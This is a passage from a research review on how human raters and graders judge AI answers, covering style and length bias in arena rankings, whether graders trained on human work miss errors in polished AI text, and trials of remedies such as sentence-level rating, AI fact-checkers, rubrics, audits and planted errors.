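Highly educated users seem to prefer longer answers too. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), 89% of users had a college degree and more than half had an advanced or professional one. An answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than its rival and only 20% when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. These figures aren't adjusted for which model wrote the answer. Most of the questions were also conversational, so few users were judging answers in their own field. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, and Scale AI suspects they saw the delay as a sign of deeper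 thought.

How carefully people rate answers may matter more than how well they know the subject. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained AI models to predict people's preferences and compared the predictions with several collections of human judgements. Adding length and formatting to the comparison changed the results considerably for votes from LMArena, but hardly at all for HelpSteer2, which contains ratings by trained annotators who followed detailed guidelines but were not specialists in the subjects they rated. If training and guidelines can reduce the influence of style on non-specialists, SciArena's hour of training may explain part of its results.

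None of these arenas showed the same pairs of answers to specialists and lay people under the same instructions, so they did not directly test how expertise affects votes.

### Bias or merit

LMSYS introduced style control so that a model's score would better reflect its ability, but it warned from the start that length may correlate with real quality. A model that works through a problem step by step will write more and may be right more often.

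If a model's answers are one standard deviation longer than its rivals' on average, a length coefficient of 0.249 lowers its rating by about 43 points relative to theirs, whether the extra text is padding or an essential safety warning. Arena makes a similar point about its adjustment for tone, since positive wording may itself go with better answers.

Some of the preference for bold text may be deserved, because formatting can help readers. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies, with 12,201 participants, which found that headings, emphasis and similar cues helped people remember and apply what they had read. Those studies used teaching materials, but people reading AI answers may benefit in the same way.

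Results from outside benchmarks do not always support style control. In RSI Arena, as in Compar:IA, adjusting the ratings for style did not bring them closer to the benchmark results. The assistants' benchmark results correlated at 0.73 with their unadjusted ratings and 0.72 with their adjusted ones.

But benchmarks can't settle the dispute. Suppose capable models happen to use more bold text, and bold text wins votes purely through bias. The bias would then push capable models up the ranking, so a perfect adjustment for it could make the ranking match benchmarks less well. Benchmarks also test skills such as mathematics and coding, while arena users often want advice or an explanation.

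Style control can also remove too little of the effect of style. Between the two rounds of RSI Arena, the median answer from the DeepSeek-trained assistant grew from 61 tokens to 508. Its adjusted rating, which is supposed to allow for length, rose from 207 points below NVIDIA Instruct to 35 points below. The longer answers may have been much more useful, or the adjustment may have missed part of the voters' preference for length, since it assumes that a given relative difference in length always has the same effect. Another assistant gained 98 points with almost no change in length, so assistants could also improve their ratings in other ways.

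The stronger argument for style control may be that an unadjusted ranking gives developers an incentive to style answers for votes. If bold text and irrelevant citations win votes, a developer can climb the ranking by adding them. In April 2025, LMArena said that Meta had entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model customised to appeal to human voters, without making this clear enough. LMArena also said that it had changed its policies and added the publicly available version to the site (quoted in Willison, 2025). Style control reduces the reward for the features it measures, though a developer could still exploit others.

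Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the adjusted and unadjusted rankings side by side, as Arena does for text, images, search and documents. A large gap between the two shows that a model's position depends heavily on how it presents its answers, but it does not show which position the model deserves. Finding that out would take randomised experiments like those on wording. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run such experiments.

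The adjusted rankings account for length, layout and sometimes vocabulary or positive tone, but none of these analyses measured how firmly an answer stated its claims. Crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study seem to have been more easily convinced by mistakes worded with certainty. If voters are too, style control would leave most of the advantage of confident wording in place.

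## Whether graders calibrated on human work miss more errors in AI answers

Most professionals learned to grade using work written by people. Polish in such work often signals care, because someone who writes clearly and lays out an answer neatly has probably checked the facts too. A busy grader may therefore learn to check polished answers less. AI systems write polished prose whether or not the content is right, so this habit could make the grader miss more errors in AI answers than in human ones.

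This explanation differs from a general bias toward well-written answers. It also differs from automation bias, because the grader does not have to trust machines or even know that an AI wrote the answer. If the habit comes from experience, it should be strongest in graders whose sense of the scale comes from human work, and weaker in those who have also graded many AI answers and learned which were wrong.

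### A worked example

In an invented example, half of all human answers are polished and half are rough. The polished ones are wrong 10% of the time and the rough ones 40%. AI answers are all polished, and 25% of them are wrong. A grader checks an answer only if she thinks it has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. She finds every error in the answers she checks and accepts the rest unread.

| | Human answers | AI answers, if she expects 10% to be wrong | AI answers, if she knows 25% are wrong |
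|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong answers | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Answers checked | 500 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 50 | 250 | 0 |
| False acceptance rate | 20% | 100% | 0% |

Human and AI answers are equally accurate overall, but a grader calibrated on human work accepts five times as many wrong answers from the AI. Her rule, which works well on human answers, fails on AI answers because she assumes that polished AI answers are wrong as often as polished human ones.

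The gap is smaller if checking is less reliable. If this grader missed half the errors in the answers she checked, much as the programmers did with AI-written checks, she would accept 60% of the wrong human answers and still accept 100% of the wrong AI answers.

The 20% threshold reflects the cost of checking. If p is the expected error rate, L the cost of accepting a wrong answer and c the cost of a check that always works, checking is worthwhile when:

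p × L > c

A grader can have a high false acceptance rate without having misjudged the AI. A threshold of 20% means accepting a wrong answer is five times as bad as doing a check. With c set at 1, accepting all 1,000 AI answers unread, 250 of them wrong, gives a loss of 250 × 5 = 1,250, while checking them all gives a loss of 1,000. But if only 15% of the answers were wrong, accepting them unread would give a loss of 750, and skipping the checks would be the right decision even though the false acceptance rate would still be 100%.

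### Polish as a sign of quality

The argument assumes that polish indicates quality more reliably in human work than in AI work. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) makes a similar point about mathematics, saying that readers of human papers develop a sense of which ones are reliable. It quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who feels less motivated to read an AI-written paper properly because its author was aiming for what is plausible, not what is true. But Buzzard is describing a paper he knows an AI wrote, which a blind rater would not know.

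The best evidence on this point comes from Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*. They collected about 2.1 million preprints and used the wording of the abstracts to estimate which authors had used a language model. They measured the complexity of the writing by sentence and word length. Among preprints posted since 2023, more complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication if the authors had apparently not used AI, and with a lower chance if they had. The researchers found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a leading machine learning conference.

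Complex writing is often the opposite of fluent, but in a scientific paper it can be a sign of expertise, and AI has made it easy to produce. Kusumegi and colleagues also found the reversal with promotional language.

They conclude that complex AI-written language often disguises weak research. But they measured quality by reviewers' decisions and scores, so the language cannot have hidden the weakness very well. If reviewers had kept rewarding complex prose out of habit, it should have helped the AI-assisted papers too. Either the reviewers noticed that the research was weak, or they marked down prose that sounded like AI. They may still have scored some weak papers higher than they would have with plainer wording, but the data can't show whether they did.

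### An experiment with matched errors

A direct test would vary how graders learn the scale. Graders often train on anchor exemplars, which are sample answers with agreed scores. For instance, the professional essay raters described in *Calibrating Generative AI to Produce Realistic Essays for Data Augmentation* (2026) studied annotated essays at each score point, practised with feedback, and had to match an expert panel's score on 60% of the essays in a certification test.

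In the experiment, half the graders would train on human example answers and half on a mixture of human and AI ones. All would then grade the same human and AI answers without being told the source. The researchers would plant errors in some answers from each source, matching the errors across sources for type, seriousness and position, and leave other answers correct to calculate sensitivity and criterion. They would also record how long each grader spent checking.

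Different explanations predict different false acceptance rates. The figures in this table are invented.

| Explanation | Human exemplars: human and AI answers | Mixed exemplars: human and AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Graders learned from human work to check polished answers less | 40% and 60% | 40% and 45% |
| Polish persuades graders whatever their training | 40% and 60% | 40% and 60% |
| Graders check claims regardless of style | 40% and 40% | 40% and 40% |

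The important figure is how much mixed training narrows the gap between AI and human answers. In the first row, the gap falls by 15 points, from 20 to 5. A higher false acceptance rate for AI answers would not by itself rule out the second explanation, which also predicts it.

The mixed exemplars would have to include polished AI answers with low scores, because otherwise the training would only strengthen graders' association of polish with quality. A third group could train on human exemplars that include some polished but wrong answers. If that worked as well as mixed training, graders would need to learn that polish can mislead but would not need experience with AI answers.

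Detecting a 15-point difference reliably would take about 350 judgements of wrong answers in each of the four combinations of training and source, or 1,400 in total. If each grader judged 20 wrong answers, the study would need about 70 graders. The real number would probably be higher, because graders differ in strictness, as the three Hannover physicians did, and in a small panel these differences could easily be mistaken for an effect of training.

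No published experiment in any field seems to have tested this, though one may have gone unnoticed in research on teaching or auditing, where people often learn to judge new work from old examples. *Calibrating Generative AI to Produce Realistic Essays for Data Augmentation* includes some of the necessary parts, since expert raters scored 96 real student essays and 288 AI-generated ones blind. But its purpose was to produce realistic essays, and it did not compare different exemplars.

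### Evidence from translation, essays and false claims

The closest comparison comes from translators, who have long had to correct both human and machine translations. In *Does the perceived source of a translation impact student revision quality*, Li and Daems (2025) asked 16 Chinese master's students to correct two short English translations, one of a news text and one of a literary text. For each text, half the students received a human translation and half received one by the translation system DeepL, without being told which. The researchers matched the translations so that each had eight errors, with the same total seriousness.

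The students corrected more errors in the machine translations. Li and Daems scored each student's revision by adding up the seriousness of the errors corrected, subtracting the seriousness of any errors the student introduced, and dividing by the total seriousness of the original errors. For the literary text, the average score was 0.30 for the machine translation and 0.01 for the human one, a significant difference. For the news text, the averages were 0.21 and 0.12, and the difference was not significant.

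This is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts, but the study did not closely match the conditions the hypothesis describes. The machine translation of the literary text had twice as many accuracy errors as the human one, and these may have been easier to spot. The machine translation was also awkward and literal, so it lacked the polish that is supposed to mislead graders. When asked to guess the source, every student who had the human literary translation guessed correctly. With eight students per version and only four sentences per text, one unusual error could have made a large difference.

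Li and Daems also describe a 2020 experiment by Daems and Macken, who misled some professional translators about whether a translation was human or machine. The translators made the most changes, and improved the text most, when they were correcting a machine translation that they believed was human. So believing that a person had written the text did not make them careless. *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (2020) had ten professionals edit documents that mixed the two kinds of translation, without knowing which passages were which. They edited the human passages almost as much as the machine ones, but the amount of editing does not show how many errors they missed.

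Essay scoring offers a clear example of a grader calibrated on human work that overrates AI work, though the grader is a computer program. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024) had ten language models write 2,000 essays for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. Professional GRE raters scored the essays from 0 to 6, unaware that any came from AI. The test's scoring software, e-rater, which its developers had calibrated on human essays, also scored them.

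| Model that wrote the essays | Professional raters | e-rater |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 5.32 |
| Gemini | 4.78 | 5.08 |
| GPT-4 | 4.53 | 5.01 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.42 | 5.00 |
| Llama (first version, 13B) | 1.82 | 4.04 |

E-rater, the scoring software, scored every model's essays higher than the human raters did. The difference was largest for the first version of Llama. The raters gave 78% of its essays a 2 or less, while e-rater scored only 7% that low. Zhong and colleagues explain that e-rater relies on features such as grammar, word use and organisation. These work well enough for human essays, where they tend to accompany good thinking, but AI essays can have almost faultless language and little substance.

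This is the same mistake as in the worked example, except that the software cannot choose to check the argument. The professional raters could, and they gave the AI essays lower scores than the software did, even though they also worked in a scoring system built around human essays. Zhong and colleagues call the raters' scores more accurate, but they had no independent measure of quality, so the raters may also have overrated the AI essays, by less than the software did.

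Experiments on false claims give the hypothesis some support. In *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?* (2023), the same people judged false information written by humans and by ChatGPT. The ChatGPT versions could be harder to recognise as false even when the meaning was the same, which makes style a likely cause. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes a preregistered experiment by Spitale and colleagues in which 697 participants recognised 92% of the false tweets written by humans and 89% of those written by GPT-3.

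The difference of three percentage points was small but statistically significant. Most tweet readers are not trained graders, and neither experiment varied what people had learned from. The results could reflect a learned habit of trusting clear writing, but they would look the same if clear writing were more convincing to everyone.

### Research ideas before and after testing

Research proposals are useful for detecting inflated ratings because researchers can carry them out and check the results. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 49 natural language processing researchers to write one proposal each for a new way of prompting language models. They also built an AI system, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write proposals on the same topics. Then 79 researchers reviewed all the proposals blind, on scales from 1 to 10.

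The reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ideas (5.64 against 4.84 on average), and this difference was statistically significant in all three main tests. The AI ideas also scored slightly higher overall (4.85 against 4.68) and slightly lower for feasibility (6.34 against 6.61), but these differences could easily be due to chance.

Prose style is unlikely to explain the higher novelty scores. All the proposals, human and AI, followed the same template, and the researchers used a language model to rewrite them in one style. The first author then checked that each human proposal still had all its original content. In a small test, experts could tell AI ideas from human ones only 50% of the time, no better than guessing. However, the researchers did not equalise length. The AI proposals averaged 1,186 words and the human ones 902, so the extra detail may still have impressed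 the reviewers.

For the follow-up, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, randomly assigned 43 of the ideas to other researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours testing each one and wrote a short paper about it. These researchers could change details of the experiments but not the main method. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers blind. The table shows the average scores for the same ideas before and after testing.

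| Score (1–10) | 19 human ideas: before and after | 24 AI ideas: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 and 4.90 | 5.78 and 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 and 4.48 | 5.65 and 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 and 4.78 | 6.00 and 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 and 3.97 | 5.38 and 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas also had lower final scores, but the differences were not significant when each idea was counted once. The study is therefore good evidence that reviewers had overestimated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, but weaker evidence that the AI ideas were worse.

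The standardised style is evidence against fluency as the cause. A language model had rewritten the human proposals too, so if smooth AI prose raised scores, it should have raised theirs as well, and their scores should have fallen once people wrote up the results in their own words. Those scores hardly changed, except for the overall score.

Reviewers may instead have missed weaknesses in the content. Reviews of the finished papers often mentioned missing comparisons, unsuitable measures and heavy computing requirements, which reviewers of the proposals had almost entirely overlooked. One AI idea, "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting", excited a reviewer partly because it included a study with native speakers of several languages. The researcher who tested the idea replaced this study with automatic scoring to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation.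 Researchers made this change to six AI ideas and no human ones, though excluding those six did not change the main result.

A version of the learned habit could explain this. Reviewers can usually assume that a human expert who proposes a detailed study has thought about whether it is practical, but an AI system can produce the same detail without that thought. This cue, however, would be in the proposal's content rather than its prose.

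The way the AI ideas were chosen could also explain the drop. The system generated 4,000 rough ideas on each topic, discarded duplicates, and ranked the rest with a model that the researchers chose for its ability to predict which of two papers a conference had accepted. The human writers submitted one idea each, and most thought of it on the spot. Picking the top-ranked ideas from a large pool tends to favour ideas that look better than they are, whoever wrote them. A fairer comparison would select the human ideas in the same way.

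These studies also do not measure missed errors in the usual sense, because a proposal that fails in testing was not necessarily wrong, and even good reviewers can't predict every result. When Si and colleagues split the reviewers of the original proposals into two groups, the groups agreed on which ideas belonged near the top or bottom only 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

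### Expert and lay readers of AI prose

Writing experts can be the harshest critics of good prose, though they might seem especially vulnerable to it. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 writers, nearly all from leading US master's programmes in creative writing, compete with three AI models. Each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors. The same writers then judged pairs of passages blind, as did 131 lay readers.

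When the models worked from instructions and examples, the experts preferred the human passage 82.7% of the time. After the researchers fine-tuned a model on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI passage 62% of the time. The lay readers preferred AI writing in both conditions.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports a fuller analysis with 516 college-educated lay readers. It estimates that experts chose the fine-tuned AI passages for writing quality 58% of the time and lay readers 70%. Experts also agreed with each other much more than lay readers did. For passages written from instructions, agreement on quality was 0.41 among experts and 0.08 among lay readers, where 0 is chance.

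Lay readers gave reasons that were mostly about flow, clarity and how easy a passage was to follow, while experts wrote about narrative voice, imagery, sentence structure and how well a passage conveyed a character's inner life. The experts evidently did not mistake smoothness for quality in a field where they knew what to look for.

The experts may have been reacting partly to signs of AI writing. A detection program classified 97% of the passages written from instructions as AI, but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models. Before fine-tuning, experts chose a passage less often the more strongly the program rated it as AI. This link was much weaker among lay readers. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that stylistic features, especially clichés, accounted for about 16% of the link among experts. After fine-tuning, the effect of these features was no longer significant.

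Fewer clichés and a more distinctive voice make a passage better as well as more convincing, so the reversal does not show that fine-tuning fooled the experts. The study concerns literary quality, which has no answer key, so a novelist's preference for a fine-tuned passage is not an error. The study provides no direct evidence about accuracy, and a physician who dislikes AI clichés might still overlook a wrong dose. However, the findings suggest that experts' resistance to AI writing can depend on recognisable habits of style, which developers can remove.

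### How graders might adjust

Experts may also be too hard on AI answers. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), raters gave much lower quality scores to essays they thought were "very likely AI". The researchers dropped 22 such ratings to keep this bias out of their measure of quality, though the raters may have suspected AI because the writing was poor. Other experts may check the claims regardless of style, much as irrelevant neuroscience did not fool the neuroscientists.

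Graders could also stop relying on polish once AI makes it common. Something like this happened on Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short jobs. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) finds that proposals written for a particular job used to signal a worker's ability, and that language models disrupted this signal. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied how employers responded after April 2023, when the site gave some workers a tool that wrote a tailored cover letter with one click. Employers could not see who had used it.

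The researchers analysed about 5.8 million applications and measured tailoring by how closely the words in a letter matched those in the job advertisement. Before the tool was introduced, tailored letters were more likely to lead to a conversation with the employer. Afterwards, this link was 52% weaker. It weakened within the first month, even though few employers hire often enough on the site to learn from their mistakes.

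The link also weakened by 36% for letters written without the tool, compared with 70% for letters written with it, so employers seem to have become more sceptical of tailored letters in general. This matters for blind rating because raters often can't tell which answers came from AI. Ramos reviewed studies in which experienced running coaches often could not tell AI training plans from human ones, and spine surgeons could not tell who had written applicants' personal statements. Such raters could not be stricter with AI answers alone, but they could stop skipping checks when an answer is polished.

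Employers who had hired before the tool was introduced adjusted more than those who had not. The link fell by 51% among the experienced employers and by 28.5% among the others. This is the opposite of what we would expect if long experience with human work made people slow to adapt. But an employer counted as experienced after a single hire, which is very different from a career spent grading.

Ignoring a cue is also different from finding errors. Cui and colleagues found that employers began to give more weight to workers' past reviews when deciding whom to contact. A blind rater has no such record and would have to check the answer itself, which takes much more work.

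Experience with AI can help people recognise its writing. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), people judged 60 articles, half of them written by AI. Five frequent users of AI writing tools were highly accurate without special training, while people with less experience did about as well as chance. But people who recognise AI prose can still miss its mistakes, as the comparison of ChatGPT's answers with Stack Overflow's showed.

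Feedback may matter more than exposure in learning to judge AI text. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), 254 Czech speakers tried to pick the human-written text from pairs of texts. Some learned after each pair whether they were right, and others found out only at the end. Those without immediate feedback made the most mistakes when they felt most confident, a problem that largely disappeared in the other group. Graders of AI answers seldom find out which wrong answers they accepted, so even someone who has graded thousands may have had little chance to learn how far to trust a polished answer.

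## Trials of rating procedures meant to reduce the effect of style

Style control adjusts votes after they are cast, and anchor exemplars drawn from AI answers would change how graders learn the scale. Other remedies change the rating task itself. Researchers have directly compared ordinary rating with two of these, judging an answer one sentence at a time and giving raters an AI fact-checker. They have also tried written criteria, audits of split verdicts and standardised style, but those trials do not show whether style then had less influence. Using planted errors to correct an expert panel's results seems to be only a proposal so far.

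### Rating one sentence at a time

A rater who judges a whole answer has to combine many claims into one score, so tone and length can influence it. Rating sentences separately directs attention to particular claims. *CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with six physicians who had 3 to 15 years of experience with patients. The physicians rated answers to 100 questions from users of a health app. Each question had one answer from physicians, one from GPT-4 and one from Meta's Llama 3.1.

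The physicians rated either the whole answer or up to six randomly chosen sentences, each highlighted within the full text. In both cases, they gave separate scores for correctness, relevance and whether the answer explained the risks. The table shows average correctness on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Author of the answer | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 0.78 | 0.99 |
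| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The AI answers scored clearly higher than the human answers when the physicians rated whole answers, but not when they rated individual sentences. The human answers averaged 106 tokens, compared with 124 for GPT-4 and 170 for Llama. Bologna and colleagues suspect that length and presentation raised the AI answers' scores.

Omissions could also explain the change. A short answer can leave out something vital even if every sentence in it is true, and a physician could reasonably rate such an answer less correct. Sentence ratings would miss the omission, so part of the rise from 0.78 to 0.99 may reflect lost information rather than a corrected bias. The study had no answer key to show which scores were closer to the truth, and no planted errors to show whether the false acceptance rate fell.

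Agreement about correctness rose from 0.74 to about 0.9. This rise overstates the improvement, because the measure used gives high values whenever nearly all the verdicts are the same. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), pairs of annotators judged whether 972 medical statements were factual. Their agreement was only 0.51 on a measure that corrects for this problem, so individual medical claims can evidently still be hard to judge.

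Rating individual sentences took almost twice as long as rating whole answers, at 460 seconds per answer compared with 239. Bologna and colleagues found that rating three sentences per answer gave much the same scores as rating six, and took about as long as rating whole answers. Three sentences are enough to estimate a system's average score, but not to reliably catch a particular mistake. If one sentence in an eight-sentence answer is wrong, a random sample of three will include it only 37.5% of the time.

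The method also worked poorly for some questions. Agreement about relevance fell from 0.71 to about 0.3, probably because a sentence's relevance depends on the rest of the answer.

### Help from an AI fact-checker

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built an AI assistant that helps check claims. It splits a sentence into claims, searches the web and selects quotations. It then explains whether the quotations support each claim and gives a verdict on the sentence.

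The test set was 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. The researchers used the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers as ground truth. The raters were crowdworkers not selected for fact-checking ability. Without help, they judged 75.1% of the sentences correctly on average, while the AI alone judged 87.7% correctly.

The main comparison of raters with and without the assistant covered only 280 of these sentences, the ones where the AI's verdicts were least consistent. The AI had judged each sentence up to 50 times, and for these sentences no more than 62% of its valid attempts gave the same verdict. It judged 60.5% of them correctly. Nine groups of raters saw different parts of the assistant's output, and a tenth group had no help. The table shows five of these groups.

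| What raters saw | Correct on all 280 | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | 68.7% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| All of these, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two AI arguments for opposite verdicts | 64.9% | No significant change | No significant change |

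The 45% is an estimate calculated from the other published figures. Only the group with search results and quotations did significantly better overall than the group with no help. When the AI's reasoning and verdict were added, raters relied on them too much, doing better when the AI was right but much worse when it was wrong. Quotations without a verdict helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong.

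Raters must also judge the AI's explanation, which is itself AI-written text, so it could bring back the problem the assistant was meant to solve. But Jain and colleagues did not vary the style of the explanations, so these raters may have been misled by the content instead. Subtracting the 45% from 100% also does not give a false acceptance rate, because the AI's mistakes included calling true sentences inaccurate.

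When the researchers later returned to the same pool of raters, quotations no longer made a significant difference. People without help judged 74.1% of the 280 sentences correctly, slightly more than people with quotations had before. Practice is a likely reason, though weaker raters may also have dropped out. Raters who saw the assistant's full output, including its level of confidence, judged 70.0% correctly, significantly worse than those with no help.

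If the benefit faded because the raters had become more skilled, experts might gain little from this kind of assistant, but Jain and colleagues did not test experts. Every form of help also slowed raters down. A bonus for accuracy did not significantly improve overall accuracy or stop the over-reliance.

The researchers had more success dividing the work between the AI and the raters. They let the AI decide the sentences it was confident about and used the raters' majority verdict for the other 280. Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences rose from 87.7% to 89.3% when the raters had no help, and to 91.3% when they saw quotations. With the more practised raters, the figures were 90.3% and 90.5%, so nearly all the improvement came from dividing the work rather than from the assistant.

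### Criteria written in advance

Raters can also score an answer against a list of criteria that experts wrote for that question. Polish raises the score only if a criterion covers it. The best-known example is HealthBench, a test of medical AI that OpenAI introduced in 2025. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares HealthBench with a newer Chinese test, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations.

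*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains the scoring. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and a grader, usually an AI model, decides whether the answer meets it. The score is the total for the criteria met, divided by the most points that an answer could earn:

score = points for all criteria met ÷ sum of all positive points

In an invented example, an answer about chest pain earns 10 points for advising emergency care and 5 for asking how long the pain has lasted, but loses 8 for recommending a dangerous drug. Its score is (10 + 5 − 8) ÷ 15, or 47%. Thoroughness can therefore offset a dangerous mistake. *ClinConsensus* has 30 criteria for each case and gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than a minimum number of them, so a few good points don't earn a partial score. But under this rule alone, an answer with many good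 points could still pass despite one serious error.

Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion, even when the criterion is a yes-or-no question about a single point. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians. Each case paired one answer with one criterion and usually had two graders. The physicians split on 22.5% of the cases. They judged criteria to be met 77% of the time, and two people giving random verdicts at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases, so the physicians agreed more often than chance would predict.

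Differences in physicians' general strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and the choice of criterion explained 15.8%. Most of the rest depended on the particular case. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when a question lacked context or had ambiguous wording, but no higher when the medical evidence itself was uncertain. Giving graders more context might therefore help more than replacing the strictest or most lenient graders.

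Physicians did not disagree significantly more about longer answers. Length could still have affected their verdicts, because two physicians who both favour long answers will agree.

Simpler rating scales may also improve consistency. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a test of AI research assistants, agreement between people and AI graders was about 0.72 to 0.76 when each criterion was either met or not met, and about 20 percentage points lower when graders could also give partial credit. Some of that gap is expected because agreement is harder with three options than with two.

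Even when criteria improve agreement between raters, they can miss mistakes that nobody anticipated. If no criterion covers an invented drug interaction, for example, the answer loses no points for it. Longer answers also have more chances to meet positive criteria, even if the extra material doesn't help the reader. None of these studies had raters score polished and plain versions of the same answers both with and without criteria, a comparison needed to find out whether criteria reduce inflation.

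### Audits of split verdicts

In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (Shin, Park and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists independently scored 1,200 AI answers to simulated patients' questions about radiology reports. They were instructed to put safety and accuracy ahead of fluency, and scored each answer as 1 (inaccurate or with a clinically significant error), 2 (ambiguous or incomplete) or 3 (accurate and comprehensive). When they disagreed, a panel went back to the evidence instead of averaging their scores.

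The radiologists then joined a senior colleague to review 65 answers on which they had disagreed. The panel saw scores and explanations from an AI judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which cited passages in the original reports. In ten cases (15%), the experts lowered their scores after recognising an error or omission the judge had pointed out. In six, they overruled the judge, usually because it had been too strict about acceptable wording.

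In one case, a patient asked for a simple summary of a report that listed four broken ribs. GPT-4o mini replied that "there are no serious fractures detected". The three radiologists first scored the answer 2, 3 and 3, but all scored it 1 after the audit. Shin and colleagues say the answer's professional tone had misled the radiologists.

The audit exposed a serious error, but one case cannot show that the radiologists missed it because of tone. They may have read the report too quickly, or taken "serious" to mean life-threatening. Nobody showed them a clumsy version of the same summary for comparison. The case does suggest that telling experts to ignore fluency does not ensure that they catch every obvious contradiction.

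Agreement on the 65 answers rose from 0.126 to 0.846, but some increase was almost inevitable because the researchers had selected answers on which the experts disagreed, and the purpose of the meeting was to reach a consensus. The experts adopted the AI judge's reasoning in about 90% of the cases, perhaps because the cited evidence was convincing, or because they relied on the judge too much, as Jain and colleagues' raters did when they saw an AI's reasoning and verdict. An audit could guard against such overreliance by showing the panel the relevant passages first and the AI's verdict only after the experts had reconsidered.

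The judge also did not reliably detect serious errors. It had given the top score to two of the five answers in the sample whose final score was 1.

A larger problem is that auditing disagreements doesn't catch mistakes that the experts share. In the invented example, the two experts with 70% false acceptance rates disagreed about eight of the 100 answers, and only two of those eight were wrong. Auditing the eight could correct the verdicts on those two, but would miss the 13 wrong answers that both experts accepted. Auditing a random sample of unanimous verdicts as well would give some idea of how many such errors remain.

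### Rewriting answers in one style

Standardising style means giving every answer the same layout, tone and approximate length before anyone rates it. An editor or language model rewrites the answers, and someone then checks that the claims are unchanged. This check is essential because a rewritten answer may be easier to rate fairly but no longer say what the AI or the professional said.

Si and colleagues used this method for the research proposals described earlier, along with a shared template that had sections for the problem, the motivation, the proposed method, a step-by-step experiment plan, test examples and a fallback plan. The template probably did more than the rewriting to make the kind of detail similar across proposals. Experts could not tell the rewritten AI ideas from the human ones, so the method may also reduce the effect of raters' beliefs about whether an idea came from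 a person or an AI.

Standardising the style of the ideas did not make the reviewers' predictions reliable. When Si and colleagues had other researchers test the ideas, the scores of the AI ideas still fell much further than those of the human ideas. Standardising the prose cannot remove an advantage that comes from plausible but impractical content. At Soroka hospital, where AI and human answers also had a uniform style, physicians were still about as satisfied with answers containing many invented references as with the others.

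Rewriting can easily change how certain a claim is. *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how to tell whether a person or an AI contributed the ideas in a peer review, gives the prompts it used to remove signs of authorship. One has a language model keep the content of each criticism but remove words such as "may" and "might". Another has it turn recommendations into statements of fact, so that advice to add a certain kind of experiment becomes a claim that the reviewed paper has none.

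These changes may suit a study of authorship, but they would be unsafe when raters are judging accuracy. "The rash may be an allergy" can be good advice when "the rash is an allergy" is wrong. Removing the hedge would make a careful answer look mistaken or keep raters from crediting its appropriate caution. Adding hedges to a confidently wrong answer would be just as bad, because it would hide part of the answer's fault.

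A better check would list each answer's claims, including doses, conditions and stated certainty, before and after rewriting and compare the lists. Someone who has not seen the ratings should do this for both AI and human answers. Si and colleagues' check for lost content covered the human proposals and relied on one author's judgement. None of these studies had the same experts rate comparable answers with and without rewriting, so they do not show how much rewriting reduces rating inflation.

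### Correcting a panel's error rate with planted errors

Planted errors can show how far to trust the panel's results, though they don't make raters more careful. The researchers mix answers with known errors, and others they have verified as correct, into the real answers. The answers with errors give the panel's false acceptance rate, F, and the correct ones give the share of right answers it accepts, H.

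A panel rejects some answers because they are wrong and others by mistake. If e is the true error rate, then:

share rejected = (1 − F) × e + (1 − H) × (1 − e)

Solving for e gives:

true error rate = (share rejected + H − 1) ÷ (H − F)

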